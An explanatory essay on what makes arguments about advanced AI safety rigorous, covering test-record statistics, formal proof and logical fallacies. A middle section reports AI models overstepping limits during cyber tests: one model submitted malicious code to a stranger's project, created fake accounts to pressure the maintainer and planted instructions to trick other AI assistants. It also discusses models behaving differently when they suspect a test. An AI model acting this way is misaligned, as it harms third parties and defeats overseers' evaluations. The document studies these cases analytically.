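# Rigour and probability in arguments about advanced AI safety

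## Safety claims that are hard to test

AI safety is the field that studies how to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm. Much of the work resembles ordinary engineering, in which people build a system, test it and fix what breaks. Some of the field's most important claims are hard to test this way because they concern what very capable systems would do in situations that have not arisen yet and that nobody could safely stage. Companies and governments still have to decide whether to train and release such systems, so they rely on arguments, and the quality of those arguments matters.

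This section uses one representative claim, called the safety claim here: a given advanced AI model will not try to disempower people when it has a real opportunity. The danger claim is that it will try. Disempowering people means taking away their ability to control the model or run their own affairs, and an opportunity is real if an attempt would have a fair chance of succeeding. A company that releases a model is relying on the safety claim for that model. In *The Problem* (2024), however, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, write that they expect "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade.

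A premise is a statement that an argument takes as given. An argument for the safety claim might have two premises: that this model has behaved well in every test, and that any model that behaves well in every test will also behave well when it has a real opportunity. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are true. This argument is valid, and so is a rival argument for the danger claim, whose premises are that any model pursuing long-term goals will try to take power from people when it can, and that this model pursues long-term goals. An argument is sound if it is valid and all its premises are true. The two conclusions contradict each other, so at most one of these arguments is sound, and logic alone cannot establish which.

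Most people will be unsure about the premises. Their uncertainty can be expressed as a credence, which is the probability, between 0 and 1, that a person gives a claim. Someone with a credence of 0.9 in the safety claim should have a credence of 0.1 in the danger claim, supposing the opportunity does come.

### Experiment, proof and argument

People can check a claim by experiment, formal proof or argument. A formal proof derives the claim from stated assumptions by steps that a computer can check, but a proof about an AI system holds only for the formal description of the system and its surroundings that it assumes. Arguing means weighing indirect evidence, theory and analogy. A safety claim is hard to test if neither an available experiment nor a formal proof can settle it before the developer has to make a decision that depends on it, even though it may well be settled later.

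In 2025 Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, used the term "conceptual research" for work that has to rely on the third method because experiments and formal methods can do little to check it. The definition depends on how other people can evaluate the work, not on the kind of thinking behind it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it falls outside Carlsmith's category because physicists could check it against predictions and mathematics. Carlsmith wanted to know whether AI systems could take over research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably act as intended. He thinks that people have been fairly good at evaluating work in the sciences and worse at evaluating philosophy and forecasts of the far future, and that some alignment questions look more like those in the second group.

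John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected that this understates how much ordinary science depends on conceptual work. When he looked up how long certain neurotransmitters take to be reabsorbed after a nerve cell releases them, some sources gave about 1 millisecond and others about 10. Repeating the experiments would not have helped, since they would have produced the same two numbers. A strict empiricist would probably have concluded only that the answer depends on the method. Wentworth thinks the shorter figure measures how quickly the chemical clears from the gap between cells, which happens mostly by diffusion, and that somebody had tacitly assumed it clears by reabsorption. Spotting such a mistake takes conceptual work. He expects that some AI alignment experiments also fail to measure what their designers think they measure, though he does not know which ones.

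Carlsmith agreed that science is full of conceptual thinking, but answered that biologists can probably test Wentworth's explanation once somebody proposes it, so the question stays outside conceptual research as he defines it. Wentworth disagreed, replying that others can check a reviewer's work when it points to a missing idea, but not when it reports that nothing is missing.

Carlsmith's distinction holds despite the objection, but the objection seriously weakens any hope of getting around the problem through testing. Every test of the safety claim assumes that the model behaves in the test as it would when the opportunity is real. In the neurotransmitter case, a biologist could block reabsorption with a drug and see whether the clearing time changes. To check the AI test in the same way, researchers would have to give the model the real opportunity. UK AISI, the British government's AI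 Security Institute, similarly distinguishes measuring what a model can do from finding out whether it will misbehave given the chance, and calls the second "a significantly harder scientific problem".

### How far a clean record goes

Suppose, generously, that the assumption holds. Testers give a model *n* opportunities to misbehave, the trials are independent of one another, each faithfully represents the situations that the model will meet later, and the model never misbehaves. Let *p* be its true chance of failing on any one trial. The chance of *n* clean trials in a row is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual statistical convention is to look for the failure rate at which a record this clean would still turn up 5% of the time:

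(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If the true rate were any higher, *n* trials without a failure would happen less than one time in twenty.

Three hundred trials without a failure therefore support an upper bound of 1 in 100 on the failure rate, 3,000 support 1 in 1,000, and about 30,000 support 1 in 10,000. Even the last bound may be too weak, because a model that fails at that rate has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 10,000 opportunities. Real opportunities to disempower people are presumably much rarer than that, which lowers the risk, but a single failure could be enough to disempower them.

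Someone who starts out treating every value of *p* as equally likely, and then sees *n* clean trials, should assign a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1) to the next *m* trials all being clean. After 30,000 clean trials, the probability that another 30,000 will all be clean is only about one half. To be 99% confident, testers would need about 99 clean trials for every later opportunity to fail. A person can reasonably be more confident than this only if they had some reason to expect a tiny failure rate before testing started, and that reason has to come from an argument.

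### Trials of the wrong kind

The calculation assumed representative trials, but it is hard to say what those would be. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes four incidents in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real outside system during a cybersecurity test. The model's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. That is one incident per 120 million transcripts, but a first scan for signs of internet access flagged only 9.2 million of them, and in most of the rest there was probably nothing real to break into. Three of the four incidents came from a set of roughly 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have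 reached the internet during a cybersecurity test, a rate of one per 47,000.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports a third figure that is far worse. In July 2026 UK AISI challenged the model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately on and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards off. The model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. The three counts cover different models and kinds of misconduct, so they do not measure one underlying rate, but they do show how much a reported rate depends on what is included in the denominator.

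In the worst of the July runs, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project, created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it, and tried to trick other people's AI coding assistants with planted instructions. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no real-world harm followed. During the run, the model called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. This left open the obvious excuse that it might have stopped had it understood that they were real.

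In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the institute's researchers tested the excuse by replaying the incident (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). They took the summary of its own progress that the model was working from just before it submitted the malicious code, edited it, and let the model continue in a simulation with no internet connection. They inserted as many as 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet was the real one. When asked directly about the situation in separate tests, with about four clarifications in place, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16 in place, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs.

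So a tester who had only asked Mythos 5 what it thought of the attack would have been wrongly reassured. Six of the seven models the researchers compared showed the same gap between answers and conduct. The exception was Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5, which never attacked. The size of the gap depends on the wording of the question, however. When the question was simply whether the maintainer was real, only three models showed a clear gap.

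Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of its runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5 in none. The drop may reflect rapid progress in alignment, but the reasoning that the newer Anthropic models wrote before acting also mentioned much more often that someone might be testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. The researchers say they cannot confidently attribute the fall in attacks to better alignment, because models that recognise the test more often would produce the same results.

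Opus 5.5's clean record came from 300 runs, so the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of 1%. But those runs were three repetitions of each of the 100 scenarios. If repetitions tend to give the same result, the effective number of trials is closer to 100 and the bound is closer to 3%. Both bounds apply only to situations that the model would treat as it treated these scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also scored zero, in 500 runs, which gives a bound of 0.6%. Its record is less reassuring than that bound suggests, because when it held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its written reasoning. If a model refrains because an attack looks difficult, that is weak evidence of what it would do if the attack were easy.

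Suspicion can also make a test overstate the danger, because a model that believes its surroundings are fake might do things it would never do in a real setting. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked in 32% of its runs, but in 89% of them its reasoning stated, correctly, that the results of its own actions were fabricated, so the 32% is hard to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such misconduct as important evidence. The July incident is a good reason to do so, since Mythos 5 attacked a real person while stating that the person was simulated. It often inferred that the maintainer was a bot because the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers have such files too. The researchers catalogued 15 kinds of bad justification in the models' answers, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was not real.

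The study covers only cybersecurity exercises and relies on what models write about their own reasoning, which nobody can fully verify. The researchers also suspect that the models were determined to finish their assigned task, which is different from seeking power over people. The study is therefore limited evidence for the danger claim. It is stronger evidence against the premise that a model that does well in tests will do well outside them.

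### The trial that nobody can run

More realistic simulations would help, and the institute is working on them, but they can help only up to a point. The July test was so revealing because it used the real internet, which also put strangers at risk. The replays avoided that risk by simulating everything, but this leaves their results open to doubt. The safety claim cannot be tested both safely and with full realism, because a fully realistic test would give a model that is able to disempower people a real opportunity to do it. If the claim is false, the test itself would cause the disaster.

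Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at UK AISI and now at the research organisation Resolution, argues in an October 2026 essay for TIME that several of the most basic debates about AI will probably stay unresolved until it is too late to change course (Irving, 2026, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*). His credence that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone is about 50%, which reflects this view and which he does not claim is precise. He concludes that people must act without waiting for answers and should pause AI development now.

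Geoffrey Irving explained more of his reasoning in a summer 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives*. He expects behaviour to change in some important way when models go from human level to superintelligence, or well beyond human ability, and all the data companies have comes from before that change. He gave a small example from his time at DeepMind, where around 2022 his team had a model that was fairly good at avoiding racist statements when it answered factual questions. After they also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. The summary published with the interview adds that developers who produce a weak model notice and try again, whereas a serious enough alignment failure may be irreversible.

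None of this favours the danger claim over the safety claim. Both remain open because nobody can run the experiment, and one anecdote about a model from 2022 is thin evidence about systems several generations later. Irving accepts that models may generalise better as they improve. He recalled that when he and Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, worked at OpenAI around 2018, Amodei was optimistic that a model trained on plenty of good behaviour would keep behaving well as it was scaled up. The two disagreed, and neither yet has evidence from a superintelligent system.

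## What makes an argument rigorous

People on both sides ask for rigorous arguments because nobody can run the decisive experiment, but they mean different things by "rigorous". Some mean formality, where a machine could check the steps. Others mean discipline, where the terms are clear, the assumptions are stated and other people can challenge the steps. Someone deciding whether to release a model mostly cares about strength, meaning how probable the argument makes its conclusion. An argument can have any one of these properties without the other two.

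### Formality, discipline and strength

Here is a formal argument: everything with property G has property P, and *m* has G, so *m* has P. A computer can instantly check that it is valid. If *m* is the model, G is "pursues long-term goals" and P is "will try to take power from people when it can", this becomes the argument for the danger claim. But the proof contains no definition of those phrases and no reason to believe either premise.

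The logician Kurt Gödel used the formal logic of possibility and necessity to derive that a God-like being necessarily exists. Benzmüller (2026), in *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4*, re-proved the results of an earlier study of the argument in Lean 4, a program that checks proofs. He also turned the steps of the argument and its variants into 294 theorems for automatic provers, which together proved 227 within ten seconds each. Philosophers still dispute whether Gödel proved anything about God, because they dispute the axioms.

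Formality was still useful. A computer-supported study presented in 2016 found that the axioms in Gödel's own 1970 manuscript contradict one another. Contradictory axioms imply every statement, so they prove that no God-like being exists as validly as they prove that one does. The logician Dana Scott's variant avoids the contradiction but implies "modal collapse", meaning that whatever is true is necessarily true. Anyone who thinks yesterday's weather could have been different must therefore reject at least one of Scott's assumptions. Lean can list which assumptions each theorem uses.

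A judgement can be strong without having the other qualities of a rigorous argument. Someone who recognises an old friend across the street is almost certainly right, but probably can't say which features they recognised, so a stranger has nothing to check. An argument can also be disciplined without being formal or strong. The UK AISI researchers showed discipline when they admitted that they could not tell whether better alignment or better recognition of tests explained the fall in attacks, but their admission was not formal and does not make either explanation very probable.

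A decision about a model has to rest on the strength of the argument behind it. But when a claim is hard to test, outsiders can usually judge that strength only if the argument's author has been disciplined enough to show where it might fail.

### Nguyen's three kinds of rigour

In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Timothy Nguyen (2026) of Google DeepMind divides rigour by the kind of work researchers do. Conceptual rigour is clarity about basic terms and frameworks. Epistemic rigour turns findings into scientific knowledge, and Nguyen judges it by whether people can reproduce, predict and explain results. Operational rigour means building systems that reliably meet a defined standard, largely through benchmarks (standardised tests) and safety procedures. It builds on well-understood theory in aeronautics, but Nguyen writes that in modern AI it "substitutes" for understanding,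 since developers can measure and improve a system's performance without knowing why the system works.

The clean test record supporting the safety claim is operational evidence. Nguyen argues that a benchmark can be trusted only if the model did not train on the test material and learned the intended concept rather than a shortcut. Image classifiers, for example, recognise cows much better on grass than on a beach. A model that behaves well only when a situation looks like a test would have learned a similar shortcut, and its score would not reveal this.

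The record on epistemic rigour is mixed. Replays showed that the July attack by Mythos 5 was highly reproducible. Prediction is much harder. Nguyen notes that there is no generally reliable way to tell when a situation differs too much from a network's training data, and a real opportunity to disempower people could easily be such a situation. Explanations are plentiful, but several usually fit the same behaviour, and researchers often propose them after observing it.

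It is also unclear what the claim means by "trying to disempower people". Mythos 5 deceived and pressured a stranger, apparently to finish a task. That doesn't count if the phrase requires wanting power over people, but it may be a minor case if conduct is enough. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about the incident and still disagree about whether it counts against the safety claim.

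Nguyen thinks that alignment reverses the field's usual priorities. Progress in capability can come from operational rigour, but alignment concerns what a system must not do, and good benchmark scores do not establish that a system will keep its intended objectives outside training. That seems right for the safety claim. But his division does not measure how strong an argument is, since researchers could do all three kinds of work well and still end up with a credence of 0.6.

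Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) come closer in *Rigor in AI*, where they divide rigour into six parts: background knowledge, norms, concepts, methods, reporting and interpretation. For each part, they ask whether researchers have made their choices explicit, which is a question about discipline, and whether those choices are justified, which bears on strength. One example is research that tries to predict criminality from photographs of faces. Even if its statistics are flawless, this work assumes without any basis that character shows in the face.

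### Five marks of a rigorous informal argument

A working list of the marks of a rigorous argument can start from what a critic needs. She needs to know what the terms mean and that their meanings don't change partway through. She also needs a list of the assumptions and, because her time is limited, to know which step the conclusion depends on most, so she can challenge it first. The author should state and answer the strongest objection, because he probably already knows the argument's worst problem and has a motive not to mention it.

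An author should say what would change their conclusion. By the rules of probability, if seeing a result would raise their credence in the conclusion, failing to see it must lower their credence at least a little. An author who says that no observation could count against their view therefore implies that no observation supports it.

Suppose a company argues, "Our model is aligned, because it has passed every safety test we have run. Its written reasoning shows no desire for power. Critics worry about science-fiction scenarios, but nobody has seen one happen. The model is therefore safe to release."

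To repair the argument, the company would have to conclude only that its own engineers can safely give the model 1,000 tasks on computers with no internet connection. In 30,000 trials built from records of similar tasks, the model never tried to take control of a computer that the engineers had not assigned to it. By the 3/*n* rule, the failure rate is at most about 1 in 10,000, which leaves up to a 10% chance of at least one attempt in 1,000 tasks. The engineers review the logs daily and expect to catch an attempt before it does any damage.

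| Mark | Weak argument | Repaired argument |
|---|---|---|
| Terms fixed throughout | "Aligned" starts as "passed our tests" and ends as "safe for anyone to use" | "Attempt" always means trying to take control of an unassigned computer |
| Assumptions listed | None, though it needs the tests to resemble real use and the written reasoning to be honest | The trials resemble the tasks, the model cannot tell them apart, and the isolation and log reviews work |
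| Weight-bearing step identified | No; the step from tests to real use hides behind "therefore" | Yes; the company says that most depends on the model being unable to tell trials from tasks |
| Strongest objection answered | No; the company answers a weaker one about science fiction | The model may recognise trials, but when the company asked it to sort them from real tasks, it did no better than chance |
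| What would change the conclusion | Nothing | One attempt during real use, or any sign that the model can sort trials from tasks |

The repaired argument is longer and duller, and it proves much less. It does not establish the safety claim, because a model on isolated computers has no real opportunity to disempower anyone. Its answer to the main objection is also weak, since a model with something to hide could deliberately do badly at the sorting task. But because the company wrote its answer down, a critic can see that weakness and suggest a better check. Many arguments will turn out much weaker when repaired this way, and it is better to find that out before a release.

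The argument for the danger claim needs the same work. The premise that this model pursues long-term goals is easy to accept if it means that the model finishes week-long projects when asked. But the premise that any such model will seek power is plausible only if "long-term goals" means caring about distant outcomes regardless of what anyone asks, so the argument relies on two meanings of the phrase. To repair it, a proponent would have to keep to the second meaning and give evidence that this model has such goals. They would also have to answer the objection that the misconduct seen so far looks more like determination to finish a task, and specify what behaviour would count against the danger claim.

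### What science admits and what a careful person may use

Even a disciplined argument may not count as science. In *Science and speculation* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, compares science to a court, which excludes rumours about where the defendant was even though they carry some information. Cotra thinks science has similarly conservative rules about which evidence and arguments to admit. These rules make science slower to reach conclusions than an ideal reasoner, and slower than some actual people. For example, Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of human carbon dioxide emissions in 1896, probably about eighty years before there was anything like a scientific consensus.

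The delay gives people who started out disagreeing a chance to end up agreeing. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. To update, a person multiplies the odds they gave the claim by this ratio. If two people have credences of 0.9 and 0.1, their odds are 9 to 1 and 1 to 9. Evidence with a ratio of 3 moves them to about 0.96 and 0.25, so they still disagree. Evidence with a ratio of 1,000 moves them to about 0.9999 and 0.99. Scientific rules are meant to build up strong evidence like this, while a careful individual may also use the weaker kind.

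Cotra guesses that if governments relaxed their scientific standards, they would be much more likely to ban vaccines than to pass thoughtful AI safety rules, so she had some sympathy with critics who called published extinction probabilities too unreliable for policy. But she also thinks that keeping the standards has a serious chance of "getting us killed", because AI changes faster than scientists can study it. A METR trial found that early-2025 AI tools made experienced programmers slightly slower, but when her colleagues tried to study late-2025 tools, the design failed. Participants dropped out or changed what they worked on because they feared having to do their normal tasks without AI. She still hopes for a scientific consensus in time, partly because each new model brings new evidence.

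*Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes the stricter side, arguing that many recent forecasts of early artificial general intelligence lack any evidence and rest on narratives and ad hoc models. According to a clarification from January 2026, "evidence" here means what it does in "evidence-based policy". The criticism may well be fair in that sense, but the forecasts could still give some people reason to change their credence. However, outsiders have no easy way to tell a careful speculator from a careless one, and there were presumably many confident speculators who, unlike Arrhenius, turned out to be wrong.

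### How strong is strong enough

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide how much evidence is enough. The answer depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, a scientist needs high confidence before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient.

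The same reasoning gives a threshold for releasing a model. Let *d* be the credence that releasing it would lead to disaster. Releasing it brings a benefit *B* if it is safe and a loss *L* if it is not, and waiting brings neither. The expected value of release is (1 − *d*)*B* − *dL*, which is positive only if

*d* < *B*/(*B* + *L*)

If the loss would be 999 times the benefit, *d* has to be below 1 in 1,000. Someone who wants to release the model therefore needs an argument that supports a credence above 0.999 that release is safe, whereas a rough argument that leaves a 2% chance of disaster is enough to justify waiting.

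Waiting can also do harm, for example if a less careful rival goes first. If this harm is *C*, the threshold rises to (*B* + *C*)/(*B* + *L*). When *C* is 19 times *B*, the threshold is exactly 2%, and the rough argument is no longer enough to decide whether to wait. People who favour delay need to estimate *C* as carefully as they want the other side to estimate *d*.

Demanding a strong argument before release is also different from predicting disaster without one. In *AI Alignment Open Thread August 2019* (2019), an online discussion among people interested in alignment, one participant separated two claims that people often confuse. The first is that building powerful AI without something close to a proof that it will be beneficial would be irresponsible. The second is that catastrophe is nearly inevitable without such a proof. The participant was unsure about the first and rejected the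 second, and these positions are consistent.

*Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?* (Uygun Tunç and Tunç, 2025) makes a respectable case against letting stakes influence scientific conclusions. It argues that this invites wishful thinking and makes consensus harder, because people disagree about values even more stubbornly than about evidence. It therefore separates accepting a claim as science from acting on it. The threshold above respects that separation, because researchers can report *d* without considering the stakes, and the decision-maker can supply *B*, *C* and *L*.

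The remaining worry is that any sufficiently frightening story will win. The philosopher David Thorstad raises this objection in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025), about arguments that humanity's long-term future should dominate our priorities. He complains that some defenders of those arguments give a disputed claim a "nontrivial" probability, such as 1%, without much new evidence, and then rely on the enormous stakes to make their case. But anyone can invent a high-stakes story. Thorstad offers one in which everybody in the future is tied up and has to listen to endless Christmas carols, and says he would happily give it a probability below 10^−100. Most such stories must have tiny probabilities, because at most one of them can be true.

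Richard Yetter Chappell, one of the philosophers Thorstad criticises, replied that people can reasonably disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with. In his view, Thorstad therefore cannot treat his own starting probabilities as the default and require everyone else to argue against them. Chappell also thinks that refusing to estimate how probable something is amounts to giving it no weight.

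Chappell is right that nobody's starting point is privileged, but Thorstad's point about competing stories still limits the frightening ones. At most 1,000 mutually exclusive stories can each have a probability of 1 in 1,000 or more. Anyone who wants to delay a release must therefore give a reason to think this danger is one of those few, and must also consider stories in which the delay itself leads to disaster. Models have attacked real outside systems, which gives some support to the danger claim, whereas nobody has any reason to expect the carols. That support may justify a short delay while researchers look further, but a long and costly one needs a better argument.

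### Partial formalisation and removing confusion

An argument can be more rigorous than ordinary prose without being a machine-checked proof. *Probabilistic Methods*, part of the research agenda of UK AISI's Alignment Project, proposes ways to make AI models' written reasoning easier to check. A model could number its claims, define its key terms formally, and link the claims in a directed acyclic graph, a diagram whose arrows run from premises to conclusions and never form a loop. The institute expects this to help human and automated overseers even before anyone can translate the whole argument into logic.

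Such a diagram would help check for several of the five marks. A loop would show that the argument begs the question, and if every path to the conclusion passes through a claim, the conclusion depends on that claim. The company's weak argument depends in this way on the claim that the model behaves in real use as it does in tests, but the company never wrote that claim down, so a diagram of the original wording would omit it. The institute lists how to gradually formalise such implicit steps as an open problem. It also wants methods that let a model replace one faulty part of an argument without regenerating the whole argument.

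Translation into logic is harder still, because "every formalization is an interpretation", as Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019) put it in *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation*. They try out formal versions of an argument's sentences and use a theorem prover to see which versions make the argument valid. From those, they select the ones under which the argument still supports or attacks the other arguments it was meant to support or attack. As they repeat the process, unstated assumptions gradually become written axioms that people can dispute.

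They concede that no machine can check whether the formal translation matches what the speaker meant. A formal theory of pets may include the sentence "Nemo lives in the bucket" and remain consistent even if "the bucket" refers to a cage without water. The method also favours translations that make the argument valid, so the validity of the final version is not evidence that the original argument was good.

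Some alignment researchers think formalisation is the wrong goal. In *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research*, adamShimi (2021) writes that "what matters is deconfusion, not formalization", where deconfusion means replacing a muddled idea with one clear enough to reason about. He learned this by rushing to a mathematical definition of goal-directedness that, as John Wentworth pointed out to him, failed to capture the idea he cared about (*Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion*, 2021). Wentworth advises working through at least three different uses of a concept before trying to unify them.

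Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that good formal work can itself remove confusion, as Judea Pearl's mathematical theory of causality did. adamShimi mostly agreed, but noted that later work had questioned some of Pearl's assumptions. He also gives people trained in philosophy and most social sciences the opposite advice, to build more mathematical models. The remaining disagreement is mostly about what to do first.

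For the safety claim, it is probably better to start with cases. A hasty definition of "disempowering people" might be "reducing the number of actions open to them". That would include a model that locks a medicine cabinet but exclude one whose advice officials always follow, even though they remain free to ignore it. The definition also has to classify the case of Mythos 5 and the maintainer. A theorem prover can't help much until people decide which of these cases the claim should cover.

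## Why a logically valid argument can still be a bad one

Anyone can make a bad argument valid by adding a premise. Suppose somebody argues that a model will not try to disempower people because its name has six letters. The conclusion doesn't follow. But if they add the premise "if the model's name has six letters, it will not try to disempower people", it does follow, and a proof checker would accept the argument. This works for any premises P1 to Pn and any conclusion C, because C always follows from P1 to Pn together with "if P1 to Pn are all true, then C is true".

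Adding a premise to make an argument valid doesn't strengthen it, because anyone who doubted the step to the conclusion can now doubt the premise instead. Adding the premise can still be useful, because it gives critics a specific claim to dispute.

### Two valid arguments with opposite conclusions

Here is a valid argument for the safety claim:

1. The model behaved well in every test.
2. If the model behaved well in every test, it will not try to disempower people when it has a real opportunity.
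3. Therefore, it will not try to disempower people when it has a real opportunity.

And here is one for the danger claim:

1. The model's developers trained it to finish long projects in spite of obstacles.
2. If its developers trained it that way, it will try to disempower people when it has a real opportunity.
3. Therefore, it will try to disempower people when it has a real opportunity.

Both sides can look up the tests and the training in the developer's records, so suppose they agree about those. They then disagree only about the two "if" premises.

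In standard logic, "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. So once everyone accepts that the model behaved well in every test, the safety argument's "if" premise is true exactly when the safety claim is true. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in the safety claim must also have a credence of 0.6 in that premise and 0.4 in the danger argument's "if" premise, so neither argument gives them a reason to change their credence in the safety claim.

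A proponent has to support the "if" premise, usually with a general rule. One such rule is that models which behave well in many varied tests rarely behave badly elsewhere. People can collect evidence about this rule, and the Mythos 5 replays are some evidence against it.

### Begging the question

An argument begs the question if it relies on a premise that nobody would accept unless they already accepted the conclusion. The extreme case is "the model is safe, therefore the model is safe". This argument is valid, and it is also sound if the model is safe, so even a sound argument can beg the question.

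Begging the question is hard to define exactly. John Stuart Mill argued in *A System of Logic* (1843) that every syllogism begs the question if somebody offers it as a proof. He thought nobody is entitled to say that all people are mortal while they are still unsure whether Socrates is. This seems too strict, because people can have good evidence for a general rule before they look at a new case. The philosopher Frank Jackson proposed a more useful test in *Petitio and the Purpose of Arguing* (1984), based on his view that arguing is a way of pointing people to evidence. Roughly, an argument begs the question if anyone who doubted its conclusion would also have background beliefs that made the evidence for its premises worthless.

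Suppose the company defends its "if" premise by running more tests, all of them clean. This begs the question against a critic who thinks the model recognises tests, because she also expected the new tests to be clean. Good evidence that the model cannot tell tests from real use would not beg the question, because she would have to take it seriously whatever she thought of the model.

People who defend the danger claim can make the same mistake. They might say that any intelligent agent would see how useful power is. The sceptic accepts this but doubts that the agent would act on it.

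### Equivocation

An argument equivocates if it is valid only when a word keeps one meaning, but its premises are believable only when the meaning changes. For example:

1. Training produces a model that optimises reward.
2. Any agent that optimises reward will, if it can, take control of the people who give out the reward.
3. Therefore, training produces a model that will, if it can, take control of the people who give out the reward.

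The premise about training is plausible if "optimises reward" means that the model scores highly on whatever its developers rewarded. But the premise about taking control requires it to mean that the model chooses its actions in order to get reward. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) calls the first external optimisation, which concerns the function that developers reward during training, and the second internal optimisation, which concerns the function, if any, that the agent itself learns to pursue.

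A similar argument for safety is that the model's goal is to help its users, and an agent whose goal is to help people would not disempower them. "Goal" means what the developers asked for in the first premise, but what actually drives the agent's behaviour in the second.

A proof checker will not detect that an argument uses a term in two different senses if the person translating it uses one symbol for both. If they use two symbols, the proof fails until they add a premise connecting the two meanings, and the original argument already needed evidence for that premise.

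The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds another equivocation in the phrase "will be incentivised". People often argue that a superintelligence will be incentivised to gain resources, and so will probably try to gain them. The phrase can mean that having the resources would be useful to the agent, or that pursuing them would be rational. Being a billionaire would help Gallow pursue his ends, but he is very unlikely to try to become one, because trying would take time and might fail.

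### Turning an argument round

A valid argument shows only that nobody can consistently accept all its premises and reject its conclusion. Someone who finds the conclusion unbelievable can therefore reject a premise instead. Philosophers say that one person's *modus ponens* (if A, then B; A; therefore B) is another's *modus tollens* (if A, then B; not B; therefore not A).

A reversal is only as good as the grounds for rejecting the conclusion. The rule that a model won't carry out an attack it calls harmful when asked implies that Mythos 5 would have stopped in the replays. It didn't stop, so the rule is false. A sceptic who rejects the danger argument because its conclusion sounds like science fiction is also reasoning validly, but has only weak evidence that the conclusion is false. A general conviction that AI is dangerous is also weak evidence for dismissing every clean test record.

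### Gödel's argument on a computer

Gödel's argument for a God-like being is a good test case, because computers have gone through it in such detail. Its one undefined term is "positive property", and a God-like being is one that has every positive property. Benzmüller (2022), in *Symbolic AI and Gödel's Ontological Argument*, gives the axioms of Scott's version in plain words:

- Either a property or its negation is positive, but not both.
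- Any property that a positive property necessarily entails is positive too.
- Being God-like is positive.
- Positive properties are necessarily positive.
- Necessary existence is positive.

In this argument, a thing exists necessarily if each of its essences has an instance in every possible world. Scott defines an essence of a thing as a property that the thing has and that necessarily entails all its other properties. Gödel's manuscript left out the condition that the thing has the property, which made his axioms contradict one another.

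A property that nothing can have, such as being different from oneself, entails every other property, because there can never be a counterexample. Without the missing words, it is therefore an essence of everything. For anything to exist necessarily, something would then have to be different from itself, so nothing could exist necessarily. But by the axioms, necessary existence is positive, and for any positive property, something could have it, so something could exist necessarily.

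Readers missed the inconsistency in Gödel's version from the early 1970s until 2013, when an automated prover called Leo-II found it (Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo, 2016, *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument*). Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo then needed a good deal of time to understand and verify its result. Scott had added the missing clause simply because it seemed natural to him. The contradiction already appears in the basic modal logic K (*Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic*, 2026), so a different choice of logic would not have removed it.

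Scott's version of the proof did better when checked by computer. *Automating Gödel's Ontological Proof of God's Existence with Higher-order Automated Theorem Provers* (Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo, 2014) reported that a model-finding program had shown his axioms to be consistent and that provers had confirmed each step of the proof. Several philosophers had criticised Gödel for relying on a strong modal logic, S5, but the paper showed that a weaker one is enough.

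None of this makes the axioms more believable. One of them requires either being left-handed or not being left-handed to be a positive property, and computation cannot determine which. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo write that discussion of the axioms "remains a human responsibility".

Computers did, however, help to show how close some of the premises are to the conclusion. Benzmüller describes a much simpler version that he found by experimenting with provers. It has three axioms: the empty property (one that nothing has) is not positive, anything that a positive property entails is positive, and being God-like is positive. If a positive property had no instances, it would entail the empty property, again because there is no counterexample. The empty property would then be positive, which the first axiom forbids. So every positive property has an instance. Anyone who accepts the first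 two axioms and calls being God-like positive is therefore already committed to a God-like being. Anyone who doubts the conclusion will doubt the third axiom for the same reason.

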